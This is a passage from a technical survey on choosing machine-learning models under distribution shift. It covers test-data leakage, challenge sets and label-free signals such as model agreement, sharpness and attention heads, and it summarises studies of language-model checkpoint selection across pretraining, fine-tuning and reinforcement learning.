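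Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz likewise do not consider oracle selection a valid way to benchmark algorithms. They want researchers to label such results clearly, avoid comparing them with baselines tuned without an oracle, and limit access to the test domain, since a researcher with unlimited access could train on it.

Both positions concern research claims about unknown distributions. A hospital with labelled scans of its own patients wants the model that works best on similar scans, and neither argument is a reason for it to ignore the ones it has. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz remark that anyone who really wanted to classify cartoons would find it easiest to collect and label a few. Someone with labelled target data should therefore consider training on some of it as well, which may be more useful than only choosing a model with it.

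### How much information leaks

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization*, measured how much researchers can gain by selecting on test data. They used DomainNet and NICO++ (photographs taken in different surroundings), which have six domains each. They split each dataset's domains into two groups of three, trained models on one group and tested them on the other.

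They compared the hyperparameter setting that had the highest ID validation accuracy with the one that had the highest test accuracy, and called the difference in test accuracy the possible leakage. They also varied the number of test domains for which a single setting had to serve. The table gives the leakage in points:

| Test domains | One at a time | Two together | Three together |
|---|---|---|---|
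| NICO++: grass, outdoor, water | 1.26 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
| DomainNet: quickdraw, real, sketch | 0.82 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| NICO++: autumn, rock, dim | 0.49 | 0.23 | 0.10 |
| DomainNet: clipart, infograph, painting | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Leakage was 35% to 79% lower with three domains together than with one, because the best setting for one domain is often not the best for another. Yu and colleagues therefore recommend testing each trained model on several domains.

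The leakage they describe is the same quantity as the gain from oracle selection in DomainBed. It distorts comparisons of how algorithms perform on unknown data, but is useful when the aim is to serve one known domain. In this experiment some of it must also be luck, because the researchers picked the highest test score and then reported it.

Test information can also leak when nobody uses test data to choose a model. Most studies in this field start from networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs, so a test domain of photographs is not really new to them. Yu and colleagues looked for signs of this leak on OfficeHome. Networks with only the last layer retrained averaged 67.9% in the hidden domain, while fully fine-tuned networks averaged 65.5%, even though fine-tuning makes more use of the training domains. When they started from MoCo-v2, a network pretrained on unlabelled images,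 fine-tuning averaged 57.3% and retraining only the last layer averaged 43.4%.

Yu and colleagues re-ranked ten algorithms using MoCo-v2 pretraining and, on the two largest datasets, two test domains at a time. RSC rose from seventh to second, and Fishr fell from third to eighth. But the average accuracies of the algorithms in fifth to ninth place were within 0.7 points of each other, so many of the changes in rank may mean little. The re-ranking also doesn't show how much of the change came from the extra test domains and how much from the new pretraining. Yu and colleagues used ID validation throughout, but accept that it may not be the best way to choose a model.

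### Narrow tests

Zhou and colleagues improved accuracy by choosing checkpoints on challenge data, yet they advise against using the results as benchmark scores. They think researchers should use challenge sets only to probe the effects of changes to a model, because the sets are easy to overfit. Many examples share a template, so a model may learn to solve one pattern without mastering the ability it is meant to test.

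This repetition affected every pretrained model Zhou and colleagues tested. After they adjusted for the number of examples, the spread between seeds was 13 to 27 times as large on the Stress Test's numerical reasoning part as on MNLI. On SNLI-hard, a difficult subset of the ordinary SNLI data, it was 0.8 to 1.5 times as large as on MNLI. They recommend that future challenge sets use more varied vocabulary and sentence structure.

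Choosing among a few finished models, however, carries far less risk of overfitting to a challenge set than training on it does. Training can adjust millions of weights to fit the examples, whereas selection can only find a model that already does well on them. In Dwork and colleagues' theory, if an analyst learns k bits from a dataset, the probability that the next analysis misleads is at most 2ᵏ times what it would be on fresh data. A choice among 20 models conveys about 4.3 bits, so it multiplies that probability by at most 20.

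On their random data, the best of 20 random classifiers fixed in advance would score about 50.9% on the holdout set, and the best of 10,000 would score about 51.9%. But the analyst got 63% by using the holdout set to decide which attributes went into the classifier.

The risk of overfitting a challenge set increases if researchers keep redesigning their methods to raise their scores on it. Zhou and colleagues cite several projects that used new training methods, ensembles or extra data to improve results on challenge sets. Recht and colleagues found that after a decade of competition on ImageNet, models ranked in almost the same order on a new test set, but ImageNet photographs are far more varied than sentences from the 30 HANS templates.

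A developer can reduce the selection pressure on the challenge set by using it only to reject models below a minimum score. Dwork and colleagues analyse checks of this kind with a second algorithm, SparseValidate, which returns only yes or no and stops after a fixed number of failures. If 20 models are tested and at most two can fail, there are 211 possible patterns of results, compared with about a million if any number can fail. Such a check reveals little about the data, but it cannot rank the models that pass.

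### Whether success carries over

A narrow test is still narrow when it is used only lightly to choose models. Boglioni and colleagues found no consistent pattern in whether models that do well on one out-of-distribution dataset also do well on another. The December 2025 version of their study covers OPT language models with 2.7 to 30 billion parameters and OLMo 2 models with 7 to 32 billion.

They fine-tuned each model three times on 32, 64 or 128 examples from either MNLI or SNLI. The prompt gave the premise, then the hypothesis as a yes-or-no question. They removed all "neutral" examples because datasets use that label differently. This left two possible answers, so random guessing would score 50%. During each run, they tested successive checkpoints on the training dataset's test data and on seven OOD datasets.

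To remove the effect of ID performance, Boglioni and colleagues fitted a curve fᵈ that predicts the score on dataset d from the ID score. For each checkpoint t, they then calculated how far the actual score was above or below the prediction:

eₜᵈ = sₜᵈ − fᵈ(sₜᴵᴰ)

The partial correlation between two OOD datasets is the Pearson correlation between these differences. An invented run with four checkpoints shows how it can differ from the ordinary correlation:

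| ID score | Score on A | Predicted | Difference | Score on B | Predicted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 53 | 52 | +1 | 50 | 51 | −1 |
| 70 | 55 | 56 | −1 | 55 | 54 | +1 |
| 80 | 59 | 60 | −1 | 58 | 57 | +1 |
| 90 | 65 | 64 | +1 | 59 | 60 | −1 |

The ordinary correlation between A and B is 0.87, but the partial correlation, controlling for ID score, is −1. Whenever a checkpoint does better on A than its ID score predicts, it does worse than predicted on B. The partial correlation is more useful here because a developer already has the ID score and needs to know what a challenge score would add.

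In the real runs, the same two datasets could have a positive partial correlation for one model and a negative one for another. Larger models did not have stronger partial correlations, and the choice of MNLI or SNLI for training made little difference. Fitting straight lines instead of curves gave similar results.

The published accuracies also show what a developer could lose by relying on one challenge set. Among the seven models trained on 128 SNLI examples, OLMo 2 32B scored highest on HANS and OPT 30B scored highest on SciTail, which comes from science exam questions:

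| OOD test set | Chosen by HANS (OLMo 2 32B) | Chosen by SciTail (OPT 30B) |
|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 84.1 | 86.0 |
| RTE | 70.9 | 70.7 |
| HANS | 66.7 | 58.8 |
| SciTail | 60.7 | 76.8 |
| ANLI | 65.4 | 53.0 |
| PAWS | 69.6 | 49.7 |
| WNLI | 73.9 | 52.0 |

On every test set, one of these two models was the best of the seven. A developer who chose by SciTail would have an average regret of 10.4 points on the other six sets, hardly better than the 11.1 points expected from a random choice. A developer who chose by HANS would pick OLMo 2 32B and have an average regret of only 3.0 points. But that model also had the highest ID score, so the developer would have picked it without HANS.

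Boglioni and colleagues conclude that researchers should test generalisation on several OOD datasets. They studied only natural language inference and could not establish whether the models had seen the test sets during pretraining. The training sets were also very small, so the partial correlations might differ after ordinary fine-tuning on hundreds of thousands of examples.

### Benchmarks that disagree about methods

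Tests meant to measure the same weakness can also disagree. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) compared benchmarks for training methods meant to stop models relying on spurious features, using worst-group accuracies that Yang and colleagues had published for 22 methods. The best method on Waterbirds was the second worst on NICO++, and results on the two benchmarks were negatively correlated. Scores varied by similar amounts on both, so the disagreement was not due to one benchmark being too easy to separate the methods.

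Bell and colleagues propose three requirements for a valid benchmark of this kind:

- Models trained in the standard way should do much worse on some groups than on others.
- Different methods should get different worst-group accuracies.
- The benchmark should agree most closely with others in which the spurious feature causes a similar amount of difficulty.

To measure that difficulty, they train one model in the standard way and another with extra weight on the examples from small groups, which discourages it from using the spurious feature. They then compare the probabilities that the two models assign to the correct labels in the worst group:

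K = log[P(labels | reweighted model) / P(labels | standard model)]

A high K means that relying on the spurious feature does a lot of harm. K is 2.39 for CelebA, 1.32 for Waterbirds and −0.47 for NICO++, so Waterbirds and NICO++ pose quite different problems. As a check, Bell and colleagues built Citybirds, a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, and its K was also 1.32.

ImageNetBG, a test of reliance on image backgrounds, met none of the three requirements. MNLI, with groups based on negation words, did not meet the third. Bell and colleagues do not see this as a fault in MNLI, because its creators designed it for another purpose.

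### Choosing the most similar benchmark

For a new dataset, Bell and colleagues recommend calculating K, finding the valid benchmark with the closest value, and using the method that does best there. They tested this advice by treating each of eight datasets in turn as the new one. They compared it with using the method that had the best average over all benchmarks, or over the valid ones only. The table gives worst-group accuracy:

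| New dataset | Best on all benchmarks | Best on valid benchmarks | Best on closest benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 87.2 | 85.4 | 87.4 |
| CheXpert | 71.8 | 74.2 | 74.0 |
| Citybirds | 89.5 | 88.2 | 88.5 |
| Colored MNIST | 70.8 | 71.0 | 71.1 |
| MetaShift | 75.9 | 80.0 | 72.3 |
| NICO++ | 33.3 | 35.6 | 35.6 |
| Waterbirds | 84.8 | 85.6 | 86.7 |
| Dollar Street (household objects) | 58.7 | 58.8 | 59.3 |
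| Average | 71.5 | 72.3 | 71.8 |

Choosing by the closest benchmark gave the best result on four datasets and tied for best on a fifth, but most of the gains were small. The clearest gain was on Waterbirds, where the closest benchmark was Citybirds, a near copy. On average, the method with the best results over all valid benchmarks did half a point better. That advantage depends on MetaShift, where choosing by the closest benchmark led to a loss of 7.7 points. Without MetaShift, choosing by the closest benchmark would be half a point ahead.

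MetaShift has a K of 0.18, and its closest valid benchmark, Colored MNIST, has a K of 0.80. Distance alone cannot explain the bad result, because CelebA was even further from its closest benchmark and the advice worked there. So the evidence supports discarding invalid benchmarks more clearly than it supports relying on the most similar one.

The advice also requires developers to know a lot about the new dataset. K depends on the model, so Bell and colleagues could not compare its values between image and language tasks, and CivilComments had no suitable match. A developer can calculate K only if they already know which feature is spurious and have group labels for it.

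## Choosing without labelled challenge data

Many developers have no labelled examples from the setting where they will use a model, so researchers have looked for other signals that could identify which models generalise well. These signals come from the ordinary validation set, unlabelled data from the new setting, the trained weights or the model's internal workings. Most studies show only that a signal correlates with OOD performance, and few use the signal to choose a model and report the selection regret.

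### Why every method needs an assumption

Suppose two models, f and g, give the same answers on ID data but different answers on a share d of the inputs in a new setting. The correct labels there might match f's answers everywhere, or they might match g's. The weights, validation data and unlabelled inputs are identical in both cases, so a deterministic method that uses no labels from the new setting picks the same model in both, and its selection regret is d in one of them. Choosing by coin toss gives an expected regret of d/2 in either case, and no method without those labels can guarantee less.

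Li and colleagues found a counting rule and a nesting rule in small Transformers trained on strings of brackets. These two rules come close to the extreme case. The counting rule accepts all of their OOD strings and the nesting rule rejects them all, so d is 100%. Deciding which rule is right requires knowing what the strings are for.

Without labels, a developer can still see where the candidate models disagree, which helps if they can label a few inputs. The difference in accuracy between two models depends only on the inputs where their answers differ, so labels for the other inputs add nothing to the comparison.

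### Loss and other criteria on the validation set

The easiest option is to score the same validation data differently. Accuracy is the share of correct answers, while cross-entropy, the usual training loss, is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct label. Two models with equal accuracy can have different losses, so loss might break a tie.

Apicella and colleagues tested criteria of this kind as selection rules. They trained networks on 26 tabular datasets and two image datasets, chose a checkpoint by each criterion, and compared its test score with the best test score of any checkpoint in the full run. One criterion was C-Loss, which limits the penalty for a single confident mistake and so behaves more like a count of errors. For models trained with cross-entropy, the table shows how far the chosen checkpoint fell below the best score, as a percentage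 of that score. Only one run in twenty had a larger shortfall than the figure given. Macro-F1 gives every class equal weight.

| Data and target score | When training ends | Chosen by cross-entropy | Chosen by C-Loss | Chosen by the target score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, accuracy | Planned end | 18.3 | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Images, accuracy | Early stopping | 18.3 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Tabular, accuracy | Planned end | 12.5 | 19.3 | 10.4 |
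| Tabular, accuracy | Early stopping | 17.1 | 16.3 | 19.8 |
| Tabular, macro-F1 | Planned end | 31.2 | 21.8 | 17.1 |
| Tabular, macro-F1 | Early stopping | 33.5 | 38.7 | 43.4 |

On the tabular data, the target score was the best criterion for choosing among all the checkpoints and the worst for deciding when to stop. A likely reason is that accuracy on a small validation set changes in steps. It can stay level for 20 epochs while the model is still improving, and the stopping rule does not count a tie as an improvement.

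The study's regret figures are somewhat too high, because the best of up to 20,000 test scores is partly luck. A more serious limit here is that the test data came from the same distribution as the training data, so the study cannot show that any of these criteria finds models that work in a new setting.

Csordás and colleagues found that loss can be a misleading guide to accuracy, even on data that tests generalisation. On COGS and CFQ, loss and accuracy on the generalisation data both rose during training. They traced the rise in loss to the examples the model got wrong, where loss grew by more than it fell on the others.

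A model's average loss can rise even as its accuracy improves. For example, at an early checkpoint, a model gets five of ten examples right. It gives the correct label a probability of 0.6 on those five and 0.4 on the rest, so its average loss is 0.71. Later it gets seven right with a probability of 0.95, but gives the correct label a probability of only 0.01 on the other three. Accuracy has risen from 50% to 70%, but the loss has doubled to 1.42, so a developer who chose by loss would keep the less accurate checkpoint.

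On PCFG, a set of list-manipulation tasks, the test loss fell, rose and fell again while accuracy kept rising, so a developer who stopped at the first minimum would miss later gains in accuracy. Csordás and colleagues recommend choosing models by accuracy for these reasons, but they mean accuracy on labelled generalisation data.

Worst-class accuracy, which worked well for Yang and colleagues, also needs only ordinary validation data. It assumes that the groups at risk in the target data are mostly those with a rare or difficult label.

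### Agreement between models

A developer with unlabelled data from the new setting can measure how often two models give the same answer. If the models make independent errors on a two-class task and each has accuracy p, they agree on a fraction p² + (1 − p)² of the examples. That is 82% when p is 90% and 58% when p is 70%, so a fall in agreement suggests a fall in accuracy.

Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found a more exact relation. When models show accuracy on the line, the agreement between pairs of neural networks usually follows a line too, and the two lines have almost the same slope and intercept. A developer can therefore fit the line to agreement, which needs no labels, and use it to predict accuracy:

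Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = a · Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) + b,

where a and b come from the agreement line. If a is 0.9 and b is −0.5, a model with an ID accuracy of 97.7% should have an OOD accuracy of about 90%, and one with 84.1% should have about 66%.

Predictions read off a single rising line help a developer decide whether any of the models is good enough, but they are little help in choosing between them. The predicted accuracies have the same order as the ID accuracies, so the developer would pick the same model using validation scores alone. A method can change that order only if it uses how each model's own agreement departs from the line.

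Agreement also fails to track accuracy when models share their mistakes. In the example of cows and camels, two models that judge by the background agree on every photograph in both places, even though their accuracy falls from 90% to 10%. A model that judges by shape agrees with them on only 26% of the new photographs, so it would look like the worst candidate in a pool made up mostly of background models. Baek and colleagues do not claim that the relation is universal, and they suggest checking that agreement follows a line before relying on it. However, a pool of models with the same fault could pass that check.

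### A test of ten methods on 29 datasets

In *ODP-Bench*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) compared ten ways of predicting the OOD performance of 1,444 trained models from unlabelled data. For each dataset they computed Spearman's correlation between the predicted scores and the models' real accuracies. They counted a method as effective if the correlation was above 0.7.

Apart from agreement, the methods with the best overall results were these:

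- The confidence method finds the threshold at which the share of validation examples above it equals the validation accuracy. The share of target examples above the same threshold is the predicted accuracy.
- The invariance method alters each target example slightly and measures how often the model's answer stays the same.
- The label-mix method measures how far the model's predictions on the target data are from the mix of true labels in the validation data, with a threshold applied to the distances.

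| Target data | Agreement | Confidence | Invariance | Label mix | Effective methods (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, artificial corruptions | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.99 | 9 |
| ImageNet, artificial corruptions | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.84 | 4 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 5 |
| NICO++ (new surroundings) | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.97 | 9 |
| iWildCam | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0 |
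| Terra Incognita | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.36 | −0.06 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 | −0.64 | 0.30 | −0.51 | 0.67 | 2 |
| Waterbirds, worst group | 0.47 | 0.22 | −0.19 | −0.88 | 1 |
| CelebA, worst group | 0.16 | 0.39 | 0.03 | −0.83 | 0 |
| CheXpert, worst group | −0.53 | 0.05 | −0.79 | −0.85 | 1 |

Yu, Li and colleagues conclude that current methods do well on artificial corruptions but generally fail on natural shifts, though their full results are more mixed. Agreement was effective on all four sets of artificial corruptions and on 16 of the 25 other datasets. Nine methods were effective on NICO++, which has a natural shift, but only two were effective on a corrupted version of TinyImageNet.

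Dividing the datasets by how well validation accuracy ranks models fits the table at least as well. The methods worked on ImageNet-V2, where validation accuracy already ranks models almost perfectly, and mostly failed on Terra Incognita and Camelyon17, where earlier studies found it a poor guide. The ten methods do not include plain validation accuracy, so the benchmark does not show how often a developer would gain by replacing it with one of them.

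Spurious features explain the worst failures. The CelebA target set consists mainly of blond men. Most blond people in the training data are women, so models trained in the standard way tend to label these men "not blond" with high confidence, which means that high confidence doesn't indicate a right answer. The label-mix method also ranks the best models near the bottom, because a model that is right about these men predicts "blond" almost every time, and that is very unlike the mix of labels in the validation data.

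A further check used PACS images grouped by the object they show, so that each group had a single label but no strong spurious feature. Five methods that can handle a single label had average correlations of 0.64 to 0.79 on these groups. Small or one-sided groups are therefore not enough to cause the failure.

The benchmark reports rank correlations but not regret. Its candidate models also differ widely. On PACS, for example, the 30 models for each target domain combine two architectures, three kinds of pretraining and five seeds, so a high correlation does not show that a method can pick the best of the five seeds for a given architecture and kind of pretraining.

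### Flatness, margins and other properties of the weights

Some proposed signals need no data from the new setting. One is the margin, how far the model's score for the correct label exceeds its score for the next best label. Another is sharpness, how much the training loss rises when the weights change slightly. The usual argument for low sharpness, or flatness, is that new data shift the loss surface a little, and a model in a wide, flat region will still have a low loss after the shift.

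In *Revisiting Generalization Measures Beyond IID*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) tested more than 40 such measures on over 10,000 training configurations. They trained small image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and tested them on corrupted images. They also fine-tuned a pretrained ResNet-50 on PACS and VLCS and tested it on an unseen domain. For each measure, they computed Kendall's correlation with the generalisation gap (training accuracy minus test accuracy), varying one hyperparameter at a time, and averaged the results. Kendall's correlation is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

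On CIFAR-10, sharper models tended to have larger gaps, as the theory predicts, and the relation was often stronger on corrupted images than on ordinary ones. On PACS and VLCS, sharpness was again among the strongest predictors, but sharper models had smaller gaps. Measures based on the gradients during training reversed in the same way. Many measures based on margins and the size of the weights had negative correlations on CIFAR-10, with or without corruption.

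Nakai and colleagues suggest that a pretrained model already lies in a flat region and has to move to a sharper point to adapt to a new task. The two experiments differ in both pretraining and the kind of shift, so they cannot show which difference caused the reversal. A developer without labels from the target would not know whether to prefer the flattest model or the sharpest.

Using the gap as the target of the correlation is also a problem, because a model with a smaller gap can have lower OOD accuracy. A model with 100% training accuracy and 70% OOD accuracy has a gap of 30 points, while one with 60% and 55% has a gap of 5. This might account for part of the reversal, since a model that has not finished fitting its training data can have large gradients and a small gap. The study reports correlations with the gap and does not test any measure as a selection rule.

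The researchers recommend using a range of measures so that if one fails, it does less harm. That helps if the measures fail independently, but sharpness and the gradient measures reversed together.

### Paths between models

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, had more success with a comparison between models. They used the 100 copies of BERT that McCoy and colleagues had fine-tuned on MNLI. For two copies with weights θ₁ and θ₂, they computed the MNLI validation loss L of the mixtures

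αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂

for values of α between 0 and 1. If the loss stays low all the way, the two models lie in the same basin of the loss surface. If it rises in between, a barrier separates them.

A barrier's height is the most by which the loss on the path exceeds a straight line between the losses at its two ends. Juneja and colleagues use a stricter measure, the convexity gap, which is the highest barrier between any two points on the path. If the loss at five equally spaced points is 0.5, 0.2, 0.45, 0.2 and 0.5, it never rises above its value at the ends, so the ordinary barrier is zero. But between the second and fourth points, where the loss is 0.2, it rises to 0.45, so the convexity gap is 0.25.

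When the researchers grouped the models by this measure, they found two clusters. Models in the smaller cluster tended to treat a sentence as an unordered set of words and did badly on the HANS items that test for word overlap. Models in the larger cluster used sentence structure. A model's position relative to the two clusters predicted its HANS accuracy much better than sharpness did, although the researchers had used only MNLI data to form the clusters. They found a similar split among models trained to recognise paraphrased questions.

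The split also appeared during training. On the paraphrase task, models near the boundary sometimes moved to the larger cluster, but those near the centre of either cluster became more settled there. A developer might therefore recognise a bad run early and stop it.

Connectivity can show which models are alike, but not which group is better. The models that relied on word overlap tended to do better on another part of HANS, where the shortcut is to treat any grammatical unit of the premise as true, so the best cluster depends on the target. A developer could test a few models from each cluster on a small number of labelled examples. This would require fewer labels than a whole challenge set, but comparing every pair of 100 models means tracing 4,950 paths.

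Juneja and colleagues report a correlation, but not the regret from choosing a model this way. They also found that MNLI accuracy differed significantly between the clusters, so ordinary validation scores may provide some of the same information. Earlier studies of image classifiers had mostly found a single basin, and where that holds there are no clusters to choose between.

Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, found where the same BERT models differ internally. They took the ten best and ten worst copies on the word-overlap items and joined the early layers of one copy to the late layers of another. Joining two copies from the same group barely reduced MNLI accuracy, whichever layer they were joined at. Joining copies from different groups reduced it a lot once more than three quarters of the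 layers came from the first copy, so the groups differ mainly in their last layers. Brown and colleagues used HANS scores to form the groups, left out the 80 copies in between, and did not try to sort unlabelled models by this method.

### Attention patterns

Li and colleagues came closest to a usable rule based on a model's internal workings. A Transformer's attention heads control how much it draws on each position in its input. They looked for heads that marked the places where a string had so far closed more brackets than it had opened, which makes the nesting wrong. In "())(" this happens at the third bracket. They called a head hierarchical if it separated these places from the others in at least 80% of the ID strings that contained both.

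Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head mostly followed the nesting rule on OOD strings. A developer who wanted the nesting rule could therefore keep any model with a hierarchical head and would rarely be wrong. But 32% of the models that followed the rule had no such head, so this method would miss them.

The researchers also tested their predictors on models not used to build them. They report AUROC, the probability that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen model that follows the nesting rule above a randomly chosen one that does not. Random guessing would score 0.5.

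| Predictor | New models, familiar settings | New models, unfamiliar settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| Five general attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Hyperparameters alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

The hyperparameters alone were the best predictor for familiar combinations of depth and weight decay (a penalty on large weights), but they were almost useless for unfamiliar ones, where the attention patterns still helped. The predictors based on the hyperparameters and the five statistics both had to be fitted to models whose OOD behaviour was already known. The hierarchical head needs no such fitting, but the researchers had to know about the nesting rule to look for it.

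The result was weaker for 79 language models trained to turn English statements into questions. Of the models with the relevant head, 76% mostly followed the grammatically correct rule on OOD sentences. The published figures imply a rate of about 67% across all 79 models, so choosing one with the head would raise the chance of getting a good model by only nine percentage points. As with the brackets, Li and colleagues evaluated the signal as a classifier and did not report selection regret.

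The heads need not cause the behaviour they predict. When the researchers made all the attention in the bracket models uniform, models with one type of hierarchical head followed the nesting rule less, but models with the more common type followed it more. In the question models, removing the relevant heads' attention patterns changed almost nothing. The heads can still be used to choose a model as long as their association with the behaviour holds among the candidates, but without a causal link it is harder to know when that association will break.

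*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that claims about a model's internal workings can serve as evaluation only if they are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Lee and colleagues judge that none of four common families of methods meets all three standards, and that the study of attention meets none. The bracket models are a counterexample on prediction, but a small one, with at most about 150,000 parameters and two known rules to tell apart. A signal found on one kind of data can also fail to generalise to another. Lee and colleagues cite a feature associated with refusing requests, which was found in a language model's activations on chat data but did not carry over to web text.

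## Whether the problem persists in large language models

Most of the studies so far trained a model for one task on one dataset. Large language models learn from trillions of tokens (words or parts of words) on almost every subject, which could make it easier to choose between them. More of the inputs they receive in use resemble something in their training data, and larger models may be more likely to learn the rule that generalises, as they were in the experiments on adding 40-digit numbers. But developers still choose language models by scores that are proxies for what they want, and in several studies the candidate with the best score was not the best choice.

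### What takes the place of the validation set

A language model has no single training distribution from which a developer could draw a validation set, because it is trained in stages, each with its own data. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in text from many sources. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate good answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and training makes those that earn a high reward more likely. The reward can come from an automatic check, such as whether the answer to a maths problem is right, or from a reward model, a separate model trained to predict which of two answers people prefer.

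| What the developer chooses | Usual score | What the developer wants |
|---|---|---|
| A pretrained model | Loss on held-out text, average accuracy on benchmarks | Good results after fine-tuning |
| A fine-tuned model | Accuracy on benchmarks | Good results after reinforcement learning |
| A reward model | Agreement with human preferences | Good answers from the model it helps to train |
| A model to release | Benchmarks, user preferences | Good behaviour in use |

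In all but the last of these choices, the developer scores a model and then trains it further or uses it to train another. The developer can therefore choose the wrong candidate even when the scores measure the current models accurately.

### Rankings before and after task-specific training

Benchmarks often rank language models differently. One possible reason is that some models have been trained more than others on a particular kind of task. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, tested this on 24 benchmarks, including MNLI, using 61 models from six families. They tested every model as released. Then they fine-tuned it on each benchmark's training data, used a validation set to choose the best checkpoint, and tested it again.

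They also ranked the models by perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, on documents written in 2025, after the release of every model in the study. The table gives average Kendall's correlations between rankings:

| Rankings compared | Models as released | After task-specific training |
|---|---|---|
| Any two benchmarks | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| Two maths benchmarks | 0.55 | 0.84 |
| Natural Questions Open (factual questions) and each other benchmark | 0.23 | 0.74 |
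| Perplexity and a benchmark | 0.48 | 0.74 |

A correlation of 0.52 means that two benchmarks rank about 76% of model pairs in the same order, and 0.76 means 88%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 benchmark pairs.

Zhang and colleagues say the new rankings reflect a model's potential, meaning what it can achieve after adaptation. They are useful to a company that plans to fine-tune a model on its own examples. For models that have had only pretraining, even perplexity before fine-tuning was a good guide to benchmark results afterwards, with a correlation of 0.78. The correlation was 0.51 for models that had already learned to follow instructions.

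Anyone using a model as released needs to know how it behaves now, but the benchmarks give conflicting results on this even when they test the same subject. As in the ImageNot study, the models were trained on the target data before the test, so the new rankings do not show that a model with fixed weights keeps its rank under a shift like the one from MNLI to HANS.

The candidates also varied widely in size, from 70 million to 14 billion parameters. A single factor accounted for 70% of the variation in scores before task-specific training and 86% after it, and this factor rose with the amount of computing used in pretraining. Much of the agreement may therefore mean only that models with more pretraining are better at most things, which is less helpful to a developer choosing between two models of similar size and training.

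### Pretraining for too long

Pretraining loss is the closest thing a language model has to an ordinary validation score, and it usually keeps falling as training continues. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found that the extra training can make the model worse after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned checkpoints from the pretraining of OLMo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, to follow instructions, and tuned the learning rate separately for each checkpoint.

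As pretraining went from 2.3 trillion to 3 trillion tokens, the model improved on every benchmark tested. But after fine-tuning, the 3-trillion checkpoint did up to 3% worse than the 2.3-trillion one on AlpacaEval, a test of following instructions, and about 2% worse on several standard benchmarks of reasoning and question answering. Its results were roughly level with those of a checkpoint trained on only 1.5 trillion tokens. A developer who chose the checkpoint with the best pretraining results would therefore have ended up with a worse assistant after 30% more training.

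To find out why, Springer and colleagues added random noise to the weights θ of small pretrained models:

θ̃ = θ + ε, with ε drawn from N(0, γ²Σ).

Here Σ is the covariance of the weights' random starting values, and γ sets the size of the disturbance. For the same γ, models with longer pretraining lost more of what they had learned. They also lost more when fine-tuned at a fixed learning rate.

The rise in perplexity from fine-tuning can outweigh the benefit of more training. In an invented example, perplexity (lower is better) falls from 20 to 18 to 17 at three successive checkpoints, and fine-tuning raises it by 1, 2 and 4 points. The fine-tuned models then have perplexities of 21, 20 and 21, so the middle checkpoint is the one to keep, although the last has the best score before fine-tuning.

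The OLMo-1B checkpoints came from one run whose learning rate changed over time, which could have distorted the comparison. The small-model experiments avoided this problem by lowering the learning rate to zero at the end of every run, and the pattern remained. But those models had at most 90 million parameters, and Springer and colleagues did not see the decline in a 7-billion-parameter model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens.

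The 7-billion-parameter model may have shown no decline because larger models are immune, or only because it had not trained for long enough. OLMo-1B began to get worse at about 2,500 tokens per parameter, while the larger model had seen only about 430. Llama 3 8B, a widely used model, had seen about 1,900. It is not known whether this ratio determines when a decline begins, so the result is more a reason to fine-tune a few checkpoints before choosing one than to expect every large model to decline.

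### From fine-tuning to reinforcement learning

One team often does the supervised fine-tuning and another the reinforcement learning, and the first team usually hands over the model with the highest benchmark scores. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (*Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, 2025) tested whether that model is also the best after reinforcement learning. They trained hundreds of models with up to 12 billion parameters and measured their accuracy on seven sets of maths problems before and after that stage.

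The model with the highest score after fine-tuning was often not the best starting point for reinforcement learning. Eight passes through the same fine-tuning examples gave higher scores than two passes but worse results after reinforcement learning. Training on the shortest worked solutions raised scores faster than training on a random selection but led to worse final results. With Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning raised scores a lot, but final accuracy stayed about the same or fell.

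Kang and colleagues looked for a better guide. One candidate was the loss on held-out examples from the fine-tuning data. Another was Pass@64, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 64 attempts. If a model solves a problem in c of n attempts, the estimate for k attempts is

Pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The result is then averaged over the problems. The table shows Spearman's correlation between the final accuracy and predictions based on each measure:

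| What varied in fine-tuning | Model | Accuracy on one attempt | Validation loss | Pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and passes | Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and passes | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama 3 8B | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

Pass@64 is a sensible guide because this kind of reinforcement learning can reward a right answer only if the model sometimes produces one. Suppose model A always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, while model B has a 40% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. On a single attempt, A scores 50% and B averages 40%. With 64 attempts at each problem, A still solves only half, but B is almost certain to solve them all. Reinforcement learning can make B's right answers more frequent, but on half of the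 problems A produces no right answers to reward.

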